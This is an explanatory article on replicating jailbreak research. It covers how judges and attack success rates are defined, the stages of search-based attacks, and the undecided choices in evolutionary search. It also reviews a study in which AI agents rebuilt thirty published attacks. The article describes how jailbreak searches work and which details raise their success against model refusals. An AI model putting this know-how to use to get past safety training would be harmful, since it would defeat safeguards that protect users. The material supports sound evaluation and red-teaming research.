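# Specifying jailbreak methods precisely enough to replicate them

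## What a jailbreak paper reports and what a replication needs

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse, such as a request for help building a phishing site. Researchers have published many jailbreak methods. Some produce a single rewritten prompt. Others are automated searches, which generate many prompts, alter them, score them and keep the best. A paper about a jailbreak method normally describes the procedure and reports how often it succeeded. To replicate the paper, another researcher builds the procedure from the description, runs it and checks whether the success rate is consistent with the reported one. With search methods, problems often begin while the researcher is building the procedure, because the paper names the stages of the search without specifying what happens in each.

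The target model is the model whose refusals an attack tries to get past. Its settings include a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), a temperature (how random the choice of each word is) and a limit on the length of its answers. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats these settings as part of the system under test, since some attacks change them without changing the prompt.

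### Judges

A judge is a function that takes a request and a response and returns 1 if the response counts as a success and 0 otherwise. The judge may be a person, a rule or another model. The toolkit *JailbreakEval* (2024) offers four kinds of automated judge: string matching, text classifiers, chat models, and votes among several judges.

These can work very differently. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, scored eight attacks with three judges. Their keyword judge passed any response that contained none of a list of refusal phrases, so an irrelevant answer could pass. Their classifier, trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers, gave each response a risk score and passed those above 0.5. They also gave a chat model the written criteria of an earlier benchmark, StrongREJECT. Under those criteria the judge notes whether the response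 is a refusal ($r = 1$) or not ($r = 0$), rates how specific and how convincing it is ($s$ and $c$, each from 1 to 5), and computes

$$z = (1 - r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8}.$$

A refusal scores zero. If an answer must score above 0.5 to pass, one rated 3 on both scales fails because it scores exactly 0.5, while one rated 3 on one scale and 4 on the other passes.

Any judge's verdict is a proxy for the one an expert would reach by applying a stated policy to the response. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the two and observe that jailbreak papers seldom write the policy down, which leaves nothing definite to check the judge against. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that a false positive counts a failed attack as a success, which inflates the reported success rate.

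### Attack success rate

That rate is the attack success rate, or ASR. In the simplest case the attack gets one response to each of $n$ harmful requests, and the ASR is the share that the judge passes:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(q_i, y_i),$$

where $q_i$ is a request, $y_i$ the target's response and $J$ the judge. Twenty successes on fifty requests give 40%. Some targets answer some of the requests without any attack, so the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) pairs each ASR with a baseline, the rate of unsafe responses to the unmodified requests. The baseline can be high: Chouldechova and colleagues cite a large evaluation in which it ran from 31% to 52% depending on the model, partly, they argue, because many of the supposedly harmful requests were harmless.

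Most search attacks get more than one try. The attempt budget, $K$, is the largest number of target responses the attack may use for one request, and an aggregation rule turns those attempts into a single success or failure. Under the commonest rule a request counts as broken if any attempt succeeds. Nguyen and colleagues write it as

$$\text{ASR}_{J,K} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, t \le K_i : J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\right],$$

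where $y_{it}$ is the response on attempt $t$, the bracket is worth 1 if at least one attempt passed, and $K_i \le K$ lets the attack stop early. The result is a fraction of requests. The MLCommons benchmark, by contrast, divides violating responses by all evaluated responses.

Papers also use other rules to calculate success rates. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an average over all attempts and an "ensemble" rate, which counts a request as broken if any of several variants of the attack succeeds on it. Some papers instead report only the rate of the single prompt template that does best across all requests. Suppose a researcher tries five templates once each on ten requests. One template succeeds on two requests, another succeeds on a third request, and all other attempts fail. The same fifty responses then give three different rates. The average over attempts is 3 in 50, or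 6%. The best single template succeeds on 20% of requests, and counting a request as broken if any template worked gives 30%.

ASR under the any-attempt rule also rises with the budget. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1 - (1 - p)^K$, so a 1% chance per attempt becomes roughly 60% over 90 attempts. A reader therefore needs to know both the rule and the budget, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define ASR ambiguously and that the released code often omits the calculation. Papers also use the same label for different measures. In one widely cited paper, "Top-1" means that at least one attempt on a request succeeded, while in another it means the success rate of the best template.

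### The stages of a search attack

A search attack produces several candidate prompts and chooses among them, often over many rounds. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a jailbreaking method as a process that takes in a model, a set of requests and a judge, and outputs ways of transforming a request. Any of these inputs can differ from the one researchers later use to compute the ASR. For example, they may develop prompts on a small open model and test them on a commercial one, or tune prompts on one set of requests and report results on another.

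The search starts from a set of initial candidates, which researchers may write by hand, generate with a model, or take from earlier attacks. Mutation then makes new candidates by altering existing ones, for instance through random edits or by asking a second language model for a rewrite. Mutation often involves chance, so some of the new candidates will fail. *EasyJailbreak* (2024), a framework that assembles attacks from interchangeable parts, has a separate part for discarding these failures, such as candidates that have drifted off the topic of the request.

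Next the search scores the survivors. The score may come from the judge that computes the final ASR or from something else, and a short methods section can easily leave this unclear. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests with the classifier, one model picked the response and another decided whether it was a success. Selection then uses the scores to decide which candidates the search keeps or alters further. It may take the highest-scoring candidates, or it may occasionally keep weaker ones so that the search does not settle too early.

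A stopping rule ends the process after a success, a set number of rounds, or a run of rounds without improvement. One or more responses are then selected for the final judge, and these can be far fewer than the target produced. In one attack that Nguyen and colleagues ran, the target could generate up to 25 responses per request, but the final evaluation covered only five revisions.

### Four kinds of search

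Attacks differ in how many of these stages they have. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a project that rebuilds published attacks from their papers, sorts attacks into four families.

Single-pass attacks construct one prompt and send it. They may use a helper model but have no loop. A replicator needs the construction steps, any helper model and its instructions, and the target's settings. Sixteen of the thirty attacks in Fang and colleagues' main results are labeled single-pass, so the problems of search don't arise for a good part of the literature.

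Sampling attacks draw many independent variants and either keep the best or stop at the first success. Their description must also state where the variation comes from, how many variants the attack may draw, and what "best" means. Two versions that draw from different distributions are different attacks, even if both could be described as "random rewriting".

Another family of attacks adapts from one attempt to the next without using the target's responses. Such an attack might cycle through a list of strategies or draw on a memory of past experience. A replicator has to know the order of attempts and, if the attack uses a memory, what it contains at the start, what the attack adds to it and how its contents affect the next candidate.

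Attacks with the target in the loop query the target repeatedly and use its responses to refine the candidate prompts. With the other families, a replicator can, at least in principle, write out the sequence of candidates without contacting the target and compare two implementations line by line. When the search depends on the target's responses, an unusual answer in the first round leads to different prompts in the second, and two runs diverge from there. The target's version and temperature, the wording of the scorer's instructions and the handling of failed queries are therefore part of the method, because each can change the prompts that follow.

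The ordering reflects how many kinds of thing a description must specify, so it doesn't reliably predict how much work a given attack will take. Fang and colleagues encountered single-pass attacks, with long, elaborate scaffolding around their one prompt, that were harder to rebuild from text than a simple loop.

### Concept, specification and code

A method can be described at three levels. A conceptual description names the stages without specifying what each one does, so a reader can understand the idea but can't build it. *EasyJailbreak* introduces its selector this way, as a part that typically chooses the most promising candidate according to some strategy, and leaves the implementation to an appendix.

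A specification describes a method precisely enough that two competent readers would build procedures that behave alike. For the selection step, it would include the score that makes a candidate promising, the number of candidates that survive, the rule for breaking ties and whether old candidates compete with new ones. It also has to cover more than the attack itself, because *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier findings that the system prompt, chat formatting, target model size, choice of attacking model and budget all materially affect ASR.

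Code settles all of these questions, including those the researchers didn't realize they were answering, but it doesn't show which answers matter. A constant in a script may be essential to the method or left over from debugging, and it looks the same either way.

Writers on reproducibility similarly grade studies by what the authors share. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) sets out a scale from a written description alone to the complete experiment. It finds that sharing the full experiment makes a result easier to reproduce, but that a result reproduced from the description alone generalises better. This is presumably because such a result has survived a change of code and circumstances.

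A study can be precisely specified and still measure the wrong thing. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a study that defines unsafe behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus". Anyone could replicate its measurements, but they would be useless for judging safety.

### Reproduction and replication

Replication means obtaining a result consistent with a paper's, using an independent implementation, so it depends on the paper's specification of the method. Reproduction means obtaining the result again with the authors' own code and data. It depends on artifacts, which ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* defines as digital objects that the authors created for the study or that the experiment generated, such as software, scripts and raw data.

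Authors disagree about what "reproducibility" and "replicability" mean. Plesser (2018), in *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*, traces one usage to the geophysicist Jon Claerbout, for whom reproducing a result meant re-running the same software on the same data, a task he thought so mechanical that "a clerk can do it". The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers with checked artifacts, used the two words the other way round until 2020, when it swapped their definitions to match other sciences but left older badged papers unchanged (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020). Under the definitions in the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), replication requires collecting new data.

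| Usage | Running the authors' code again | Obtaining the result independently |
|---|---|---|
| Claerbout, according to Plesser | Reproducibility | Replicability |
| ACM, badges to May 2020 | Replicability | Reproducibility |
| ACM, badges since May 2020 | Reproducibility | Replicability |
| Goodman and colleagues, according to Plesser | Methods reproducibility | Results reproducibility |
| National Academies | Reproducibility | Replicability, with new data |

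Machine-learning papers use the terms even more loosely. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, reviewed 101 papers and found that authors used the terms interchangeably for eight different concerns. They call replicability "highly understudied" and point to the labour of writing a method's code from scratch. Jailbreak papers also use the terms loosely. Fang and colleagues say that they "reproduce" thirty attacks, but they built eight of them from the text of the original papers alone, which makes those eight replications in the sense above.

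Neither activity should yield an identical rate, because targets sample their responses at random and a commercial model may behave differently from one call to the next even under fixed settings. A sensible check is whether the two rates agree within the variation expected across repeated runs, which requires an estimate of that variation.

### Who needs replicable attacks

Red teaming, the practice of probing a system for failures, often aims only to show that a failure exists, and a saved prompt and response are enough for that. A precise specification of the method is needed when someone wants to use the attack's success rate.

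Researchers who claim that a new method beats an old one can rarely reuse the old method's published success rate, because the budget, judge or aggregation rule will differ. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing such mismatched figures to a drug trial that compares two-year survival in one group with three-year survival in the other. A fair comparison requires running the old attack again under the new conditions, which is possible only if someone can rebuild it.

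A low ASR may mean a strong defence or a weak attack, and a developer testing a defence can't tell which from the ASR alone. If the developer fills the gaps in an attack's description badly, the rebuilt attack will tend to underperform, which will make the defence look stronger than it is.

Evaluators who track models over time need the attack to stay fixed while the models change. Otherwise, a drop in ASR may only reflect a different implementation. They also need new attacks quickly, but Fang and colleagues report that engineers have typically added published attacks to shared test suites by hand, weeks or months after publication, and that the quality of each implementation depends on how the engineer reads the paper.

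## Evolutionary search: what "mutate and select" leaves undecided

One group of search attacks adapts two older techniques, genetic algorithms and fuzzing. A genetic algorithm is an optimisation method that imitates natural selection. It scores the fitness of each candidate solution in a population, then makes new candidates from the better ones by mutation and by crossover, which joins parts of two parents. Each pass through this cycle is a generation. Fuzzing tests software by altering sample inputs and keeping the altered ones that make the program crash or behave in a new way. In the jailbreak versions, the candidates are prompts, and the score reflects how the target model reacts to them.

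An evolutionary jailbreak attack starts from some prompts, mutates them, selects the best and repeats until one succeeds. That summary leaves many decisions to anyone who wants to build the attack. Researchers in evolutionary computation, which covers genetic algorithms and related methods, have worried since the late 1990s about which of those decisions papers should report. Their experiments mostly concern problems such as delivery routes and mathematical test functions, but they use the same loop.

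### The first candidates

A replicator needs the number of initial candidates and either their text or the procedure that produced them. The replicator also needs to know whether the search restarts for each harmful request. If it carries survivors over from one request to the next, later requests may start from better candidates than earlier ones, so the order of the requests becomes another setting to report.

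The search may or may not score the initial candidates before mutating them. If it does, and a prompt from an earlier attack succeeds unaltered, the ASR counts that success even though the search contributed nothing to it.

### Mutation

When a program makes random edits, the description has to specify what unit the program edits (a character, a word, a sentence), what it replaces the old text with, and how often. A "mutation rate of 10%" could mean that each word has a 10% chance of changing, or that each candidate has a 10% chance of being edited at all. With 200-word prompts, about 20 words change in every prompt under the first reading, while nine prompts in ten stay the same under the second. If the program uses crossover, the description also has to specify how it pairs the parents and where it cuts them.

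When a second language model does the rewriting, its instructions replace those rules. The replicator also needs the model's version and temperature, the number of rewrites per parent, and whatever the model is given besides the prompt, such as the target's last response or the score. The rewriting model may refuse, so the method also needs a rule for handling refusals.

In the rewriting attack that Nguyen and colleagues ran, the target model also rephrased the prompts and judged whether responses were refusals. Changing the target in such an attack also changes the mutation step and the internal scorer, so the ASRs of two targets come from different searches.

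### Scores, ties and invalid candidates

The score may be graded or pass-or-fail. The difference matters most early in a search, before any candidate has succeeded. With a pass-or-fail score, every candidate is tied at zero at that point, and only the tie-breaking rule determines which ones survive. "Select the best" is compatible with keeping the oldest, the newest, the shortest or a random few.

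Because the target's responses vary, a poor candidate can score well by chance. The search can guard against this by averaging scores over several responses per candidate, which uses more of the attempt budget, or by scoring survivors again in the next round. The description should also state whether the search keeps duplicates, since copies of one prompt can fill the population. If the search discards them, the description should state whether it draws replacements and whether the discarded copies count against the attempt budget.

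Some candidates are unusable. Kononova, Vermetten and colleagues (2022), in *The importance of being constrained*, studied this problem in Differential Evolution, a relative of the genetic algorithm that searches over lists of numbers. Each number has a permitted range, and mutation can push it outside. Longer lists are more likely to be invalid. If each number has a 5% chance of leaving its range, about 64% of candidates with 20 numbers are invalid. An implementation can move the stray number to the nearest limit, reflect it back inside, wrap it round to the other end of the range or draw a new one. Kononova and colleagues found that this choice changed the algorithm's performance and the diversity of its population, and that it mattered more for longer lists. They argue that nobody should call a result reproducible unless the paper states how out-of-range numbers were handled.

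Kononova and colleagues reviewed recent papers that proposed new variants of Differential Evolution, and only 11 of the 27 they list stated a rule. Another seven built on an older algorithm whose rule they may have inherited. Eight gave neither a rule nor any code, and one gave the rule only in its code. A replicator couldn't safely rely on the default in a standard software library, because the libraries they checked have different defaults.

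A jailbreak search also produces invalid candidates, such as prompts too long for the target, rewrites that have lost the original request, and queries that return an error. It can handle them in much the same ways, by dropping, repairing or replacing the candidate, or giving it the lowest score. How much the choice matters for prompts is an open question, since the experiments on Differential Evolution involved only numbers.

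### Survivors

"Select" can mean choosing parents or choosing survivors. *Evolutionary Algorithms* (2015), an introduction for bioinformatics, treats these as separate steps, although most methods for choosing parents also work for choosing survivors. The search may take the highest scorers, or it may hold small tournaments, in which it draws a few candidates at random and keeps the best. The new candidates may then replace the old population, compete with it for places, or join the best candidates from the previous round, which are kept automatically.

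Naming a selection rule and its parameter, such as a tournament between two candidates, can still leave the search's behaviour open. Some searches replace a whole generation at once, while "steady-state" searches replace one candidate at a time. *Fitness Uniform Optimization* cites a finding that, without crossover, two-candidate tournaments favour high scorers about twice as strongly in a steady-state search as in a generational one. Run lengths are also measured differently. A steady-state run can last 100,000 cycles or more, and the same paper divides this by the population size to get a rough number of generations.

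### Stopping and restarting

*EISPY2D* (2021), a software library for a class of electromagnetics problems, offers five stopping rules. The search can end after a set number of rounds or of evaluations (calculations of a candidate's score), after a set number of either without improvement, or when it reaches a set score. "Until convergence" could describe at least two of these rules, and each needs a number.

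A limit on rounds doesn't fix the number of evaluations, because a round can contain any number of candidates. *Maximum number of generations as a stopping criterion considered harmful* (Ravber, Liu and colleagues, 2022) argues against using such a limit. If the program checks a limit on evaluations only between rounds, the total can differ from the number the user set, according to *The MOEADr Package* (2018). With 30 candidates per round and a limit of 100 evaluations, the search will run 120.

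The stopping rule can also interact with the choice of first candidates. *Genetic Algorithms for Multiple-Choice Problems* (2010) describes a search that ended after 30 generations without improvement, a limit chosen by testing several values and weighing running time against solution quality. This rule treats a long lull as a sign of convergence, which may be wrong if the starting population already contains a nearly optimal solution. The paper describes this case as very unlikely because random starting solutions are seldom good. A jailbreak search that starts with prompts from earlier attacks can't make the same assumption about its starting candidates.

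There is little settled guidance on choosing a stopping rule, at least for searches with several objectives. Kitamura and Tanabe (2026), in *Benchmarking Stopping Criteria for Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization*, report that stopping rules for these searches have received little attention and that researchers have rarely developed new ones in recent years. For searches with a single objective, *Quantitative Performance Analysis of Stopping Criteria for CMA-ES* (2026) grades a rule against the evaluation at which a run's best solution last improved. A rule that stops exactly there scores 0, and any later evaluations are wasted, but nobody can identify that point during the run.

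The choice of stopping point also affects comparisons between methods, because one algorithm may lead early and another late. *Use of statistical outlier detection method in adaptive evolutionary algorithms* (2009) argues that a single stopping point biases any general conclusion about an algorithm's usefulness, and compares its algorithms at 20 points, one every 100 generations.

A search that stalls may restart with new candidates instead of ending. The description then has to cover what triggers the restart, what data carries over from before it, and whether the attempt budget resets.

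### The candidate that the search returns

The search may return the highest-scoring candidate from the whole run or from the last round, the first candidate to pass a threshold, or every survivor. If scores are noisy, the top candidate from the whole run may have come first by luck.

The researcher must also decide whether the final judge scores the response saved during the search or a new response to the same prompt. A new response tests whether the prompt works more than once, so the two choices can produce different ASRs from the same set of prompts.

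### A search for a slogan

An example shows how these choices change a result. Suppose a company wants a slogan that a particular reader will accept. A program produces four slogans per round, altering the better ones from the previous round, and an internal scorer rates each slogan from 0 to 1. The reader sees only the slogan the program returns.

The highest-scoring slogans from the first three rounds have internal scores of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The reader would accept only the one from the third round.

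| Rule | Evaluations | Score of the returned slogan | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when a slogan scores 0.7 or more | 8 | 0.7 | Failure |
| Run three rounds and return the best | 12 | 0.9 | Success |
| Stop when a slogan scores more than 0.7 | 12 | 0.9 | Success |

"The program repeatedly mutates slogans and selects the highest-scoring one" describes all three rules. In code, the first and last rules may differ by a single character. Each rule is also ambiguous. If the program checks scores after every slogan instead of every round, and the 0.7 slogan comes second in its round, the first rule uses 6 evaluations. If "three rounds" doesn't include the initial four slogans, the program makes 16 evaluations and may return a slogan that none of the other versions produced.

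None of these programs has a bug. Stopping at 0.7 saved a third of the evaluations, but it failed because the internal scorer gave a passing score to a slogan that the reader disliked. If one request in ten on a jailbreak benchmark followed the same pattern, the choice between the first two rules would change the ASR by 10 percentage points.

### What evaluators had to look up

Researchers who run other people's attacks often have to get such settings from somewhere other than the paper. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks, including AutoDAN, which uses a genetic search. Their entry for AutoDAN's configuration opens with "Repository defaults according to the thesis", so the values came from the attack's public code by way of a thesis. The entry covers the number of optimisation steps, the number of candidates per step, the share of top candidates that the search carries over, the crossover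 rate, the number of crossover points, the frequency of one sampling step, and the mutation rate.

That is more detail than many summaries would give, but all of it is numerical. The entry omits where the first candidates come from, how the search handles ties and invalid candidates, and whether it can end early. A reader would have to look for those details in the version of the code that Nguyen and colleagues used, since maintainers can change defaults.

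Fang and colleagues also turned to official code when a paper was ambiguous about default values, how a program assembles a prompt from its parts, the order of operations, or what happens when a query fails. They add that small departures in a prompt template or in the order of operations can materially change how an attack behaves, yet go unnoticed when someone only runs the program to see whether it works.

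Many jailbreak papers seem to omit some of these settings, but this is a judgement from cases like these two rather than a count. The share of papers that omit a setting could differ a great deal from one stage to another.

### What evolutionary computation asks authors to state

Evolutionary computation has both reproducibility guidelines and an audit of how closely authors meet such standards. *Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (López-Ibáñez, Branke and Paquete, 2021) asks authors to describe every parameter and its range of possible values, and to explain how they chose the values they used in enough detail for others to repeat the tuning. Authors should also record the random seeds and exact software versions, and tune the algorithm on different problems from the ones they test it on. They should publish the solutions as well as the scores, because some scoring errors can't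 be detected without the solutions. In a jailbreak search, the solutions are working attack prompts, which are harder to publish than delivery routes.

López-Ibáñez and colleagues also divide the conditions of an experiment into random factors, such as the seed, and fixed factors, such as the parameter settings, the budget and the test problems. A replication uses new seeds but keeps the same fixed factors. Researchers who change the fixed factors too are testing whether the result generalises. A replicator who has to guess a fixed factor can't tell which kind of study they are running. If the new success rate is lower, the original claim may be wrong, or it may be true only for the unreported settings.

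They attribute much of the problem to unintentionally ambiguous descriptions, page limits that force authors to cut details, and career incentives that favor new papers over well-documented code. They also describe a bias in how researchers check their work. Researchers will look for a bug when their own new method performs badly, but they have less reason to look when their implementation of a rival method does. The same bias could easily affect someone who rebuilds an old attack as a baseline for a new one.

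Da Ros, Začiragić and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation*, applied a reporting checklist to 168 papers published from 2016 to 2025 in one track of the field's main genetic-algorithms conference. On average, papers met 62% of the items that applied to them, even though the assessors gave credit for partial information. Random seeds and artifacts were among the least often reported items. Only three papers came with enough material to attempt a full reproduction without contacting the authors. Papers nominated for the best-paper award did not score statistically significantly higher than the rest.

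Da Ros and colleagues particularly criticize phrases such as "default settings" and "standard parameters", which leave the reader to work out the actual configuration. Their own checklist covers pseudocode, final parameter values, the tuning budget and the number of runs, but not the stopping rule. Yet Ravber, Šmid and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Comparison of Single-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms Implemented in Different Frameworks*, name differences in stopping criteria as one of the obstacles to comparing algorithms fairly. A paper could therefore do well on the checklist and still leave unclear which of the programs that fit "mutate and select" it used.

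Da Ros and colleagues also had a language model fill in the checklist. The model agreed with the human assessors only 39% of the time on whether a paper specified its test problems. Da Ros and colleagues think this is mainly because the model tended to accept general statements, such as a mention of a random split, where the assessors wanted the exact list of problems or the seed that produced it. A human reader could make the same mistake with a jailbreak paper, since a sentence that names the selection step seems to explain how selection works until someone tries to write the code.

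Some omissions are harmless. In *Investigating the Parameter Space of Evolutionary Algorithms*, Sipper, Fu and colleagues (2017) tested several algorithms extensively and found that a great many parameter settings worked for the problems they studied. López-Ibáñez and colleagues stress that settings can matter, citing work in which automatic tuning substantially improved even the algorithm that had won a 2005 competition, and other work in which tuning changed the rankings of competing solvers.

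These findings are compatible, because a setting can solve a problem without being the best one available. Replicating an ASR is a stricter test than finding a setting that works, because two configurations may both eventually break a target but succeed on different shares of the requests within the same budget. López-Ibáñez and colleagues recommend that authors vary their settings and report whether the main conclusion still holds. A replicator could then see which missing values are safe to guess.

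## Rebuilding thirty attacks from their papers

Researchers can test whether a paper specifies its attack by building the attack from the paper and comparing its success rate with the reported one. Fang and colleagues did this for thirty published attacks with Jailbreak Foundry, a system of AI agents that reads a paper, writes a program for its attack and audits the program before testing it. The agents could also consult official code for 22 of the attacks, but had only the text for the other eight.

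The rebuilt attacks' success rates averaged 0.26 percentage points above the published ones. This close average isn't strong evidence that jailbreak papers contain enough detail to replicate, because individual attacks missed the published rate by up to 20 points, and some of the matches came after a repair step that used the published rate as its target.

### A planner, a coder and an auditor

Three language models divide the work. The planner (Google's Gemini 3 Pro) reads the whole paper, including the appendices, and writes a plan that lists the attack's steps, formulas, parameters, default values and stopping conditions. It also copies every prompt and template into the plan word for word, because these contain much of the logic of many attacks. The coder (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5) turns the plan into a program, and the auditor (OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex) compares the program with the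 plan line by line.

The program plugs into a shared framework that handles tasks such as calling models, retrying failed calls and keeping logs. Most jailbreak attacks are small programs built around the same loop of querying a model and judging its answer, so the framework can do much of the work, and shared code makes up 82.5% of the combined codebase. This helps explain why the agents needed only 28.2 minutes per attack on average, with a range from 3 to 96 minutes.

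The auditor accepts a program only if it finds no deviation from the plan. Every step must be present, in the same order and with the same branches and loops. Prompts, formulas and default values must match. The program must include any restarts, retries or candidate selection that are part of the attack, and let users adjust them. The auditor also rejects undocumented additions that change the attack's behaviour. The auditor never runs the program. A separate test script does, but it only has to run without crashing on at least one request, which wouldn't reveal a wrong tie-breaking rule.

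If the auditor finds a problem, it sends the coder a list of corrections with line numbers, and the two repeat the process. The loop ends when the auditor accepts the program or after a fixed number of rounds, so a program can move on without being accepted. Eleven of the thirty attacks took five rounds, the most for any attack.

A program that passes the audit matches the plan, but the plan may differ from the paper. The coder and the auditor have instructions not to read the paper, and the auditor must not object to code that follows the plan but departs from the paper. If the planner misunderstands a selection rule, the coder will build the wrong rule and the auditor will approve it.

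Fang and colleagues tested how much the planner matters by replacing it with another model, Kimi K2.5, on three attacks. On GTA, an elaborate attack that talks to the target over several turns, the ASR fell from 100% to 46%. Using no plan gave 94%, so Kimi's plan was much worse than none. On PUZZLED, a simple attack with no official code, the ASR rose slightly with Kimi, from 79.2% to 82%. Both planners had the same paper and official code for GTA, so either Kimi was not a competent reader or those materials don't specify the attack precisely enough.

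### Filling the gaps

When a paper leaves a choice open, the planner takes the answer from the official code, if there is any. The auditor gives priority to the plan, then to the framework's requirements, and uses the official code only for anything still unsettled. When there is no official code, the agents make the choice themselves, and the auditor records the ambiguity and checks only that the choice is consistent with the plan and the framework.

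Fang and colleagues don't report how many of those ambiguities they recorded for each paper, which would show how many decisions it had left to the reader. The number of audit rounds is a rough substitute, since they think it mainly reflects how hard an attack is to implement, including how clear its specification is. The text-only attacks took 4.0 rounds on average, compared with 3.0 for the attacks with code.

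The framework also makes some choices the same way for every attack. For example, when a call to a model keeps failing after four automatic retries, the framework leaves that request out of the ASR. Suppose an attack succeeds on 40 of 50 requests, fails on five and hits errors on the other five. The framework would report 40 out of 45, or 89%, while a paper that counts errors as failures would report 80%. According to the coder's instructions, this rule is meant to keep failed attacks from inflating the rate, but here it raises the rate by 9 points.

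### How close the rates came

The study covers only papers that reported results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, two public sets of harmful requests. Fang and colleagues picked a setting from each paper's main results table, using the most recent GPT-family target when there were several. They then ran the rebuilt attack with the same requests, target, attack settings and judge wherever they could.

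Eighteen of the thirty rebuilt attacks came within 5 points of the published ASR, six missed by 5 to 10 points, and six missed by more than 10. The gaps range from −16 points for ISA to +20 for SATA-MLM. Two attacks matched exactly, 14 overshot, and 14 undershot, so the gaps largely cancel in the mean. The mean absolute gap is 5.9 points.

These figures are calculated from the ASRs in the main results table because three of the gaps printed there don't match the ASRs. The table gives RTS-Attack a gap of −2.2 points, but its ASR is 96.2% in the original paper and 92.0% in the rebuilt version, a gap of −4.2. TrojFill's printed gap is −6.3 and should be −9.5, and QueryAttack's is +1.2 and should be +1.8. Using the printed gaps would give a mean absolute gap of 5.7 points. The headline figure of +0.26 agrees with the ASRs.

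Some of the variation is probably due to chance. The table gives one ASR per rebuilt attack, with no range from repeated runs. If an attack succeeds 80% of the time and each run covers 50 requests, the difference between two runs of the same program can have a standard deviation as large as 8 points. Many of the thirty gaps are smaller than that.

The attacks rebuilt from text alone tended to fall short of their published rates, while those with official code came out slightly above theirs:

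| | Text alone (8 attacks) | Text and official code (22 attacks) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean published ASR | 90.0% | 81.8% |
| Mean gap | −4.5 points | +2.0 points |
| Median gap | −5.1 points | +0.5 points |
| Mean absolute gap | 5.2 points | 6.2 points |

The difference of about 6 points in ASR between rebuilt attacks with and without official code may not be caused by the code, because code release wasn't random and the two groups differ in other ways. Researchers who release code may also describe their methods more carefully. The published ASRs differ too, and an attack with a published ASR of 90% can't overshoot it by more than 10 points. The four attacks that overshot by more than 10 points all had official code and published ASRs of 76% or lower.

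The groups also differ in their judges. Fang and colleagues replaced human judges with GPT-4o for three of the eight text-only papers, but for none of the other 22 attacks. The substitution doesn't seem to explain the shortfall, since the other five text-only attacks have an even lower mean gap of −5.5 points. But the groups are so small that a few attacks can move the averages a lot. They also contain near-duplicates, because the thirty attacks come from only 26 papers and some are variants that share most of their code.

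The text-only attacks were slightly closer to their published rates, by absolute distance, than the attacks with code. In a replication, a rate 15 points too high is as much of a mismatch as one 15 points too low, though a developer who wants a strong attack might not mind an overshoot.

### The same attack with and without its code

For a better comparison, Fang and colleagues held the attack fixed. They took five attacks that had official code and built each one twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper and the code. The mean attack success rate was 66.5% from the paper alone and 86.3% with the code, compared with 77.0% in the original papers.

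The gain from the code varied from about 5 points to 49. Subtracting each attack's gain from its ASR in the main results gives the approximate text-only rates:

| Attack | Published ASR | Built from text (approx.) | Built with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| EquaCode | 87.1% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| ABJ | 82.1% | 81.8% | 87.0% |
| SATA-ELP | 48.0% | 54.3% | 64.4% |
| SATA-MLM | 68.0% | 53.2% | 88.0% |
| GTA | 100.0% | 51.4% | 100.0% |

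The averages of these columns differ from those in the paper by less than a point, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

Using the code raised the ASR of all five attacks, but it moved four of them further from their published rates. The text-only version of ABJ was within half a point of the published rate, while the version with code exceeded it by 5 points. The exception was GTA, whose ASR was about half the published rate without the code and matched it exactly with the code.

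The choice of attacks probably exaggerates the benefit of rebuilding with code. The five attacks Fang and colleagues chose were recent methods, those with the largest gains in their main results, and one older baseline. An attack may have beaten its published rate partly by luck, and choosing it for that reason builds the luck into the figure for rebuilding with code. Two of the five are variants of the same method. The 20-point average is therefore weak evidence of what a typical attack would gain.

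The agents did not run the official code in either version. They read it to learn how each method works and then wrote their own. Running the official code in the same week as the rebuilt attacks, against the same targets, would have shown whether an overshoot came from the rebuilding or from changes in the target or judge since publication.

### What the code supplied

Fang and colleagues conclude that official code mostly settles low-level choices, such as default values, message formatting, and branching and stopping conditions, and rarely adds to an attack's central idea. For the attacks they tested, the code also had longer role descriptions and stricter output format rules than the text-only versions.

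Retries can matter as much as any of these. Suppose an attack calls a helper model three times per request, and each call has a 20% chance of returning text that the program can't use. Without retries, all three calls work for only 51% of requests. If the program retries each failed call once, that rises to 88%. A methods section might reasonably omit the retry as a minor implementation detail, and a replicator who followed the section exactly would then get a much lower ASR.

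Such details add up in attacks with a lot of scaffolding, which is the role descriptions, output formats, parsing and error handling around the central idea. GTA's rebuilt program is the longest in the study, at 1,385 lines, and it gained the most from official code. EquaCode's has 118 lines and gained about 5 points.

DeepInception's official repository has 536 lines, of which Fang and colleagues count 18 as the core of the attack. Outside the core, much of a typical repository is evaluation scripts, logging and data handling, which a replicator can safely replace. It is hard to tell those lines apart from ones that affect the result, such as a retry rule that doubles the ASR.

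Rebuilt attacks don't always reach their published rates, even when official code is available. The rebuilt version of ISA fell 16 points short, although a later review found that its core logic matched the official program. Fang and colleagues suspect that the shortfall came from message formatting, the default limit on response length, the judge's instructions and differences between model providers.

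### Matching rates and matching attacks

Two different programs can have the same ASR, especially when it's near 100%, and half of the thirty published rates are above 90%. For GTA, removing the auditor from the system gave an ASR of 98% and removing the planner gave 94%, so even programs built quite differently would have looked like good replications.

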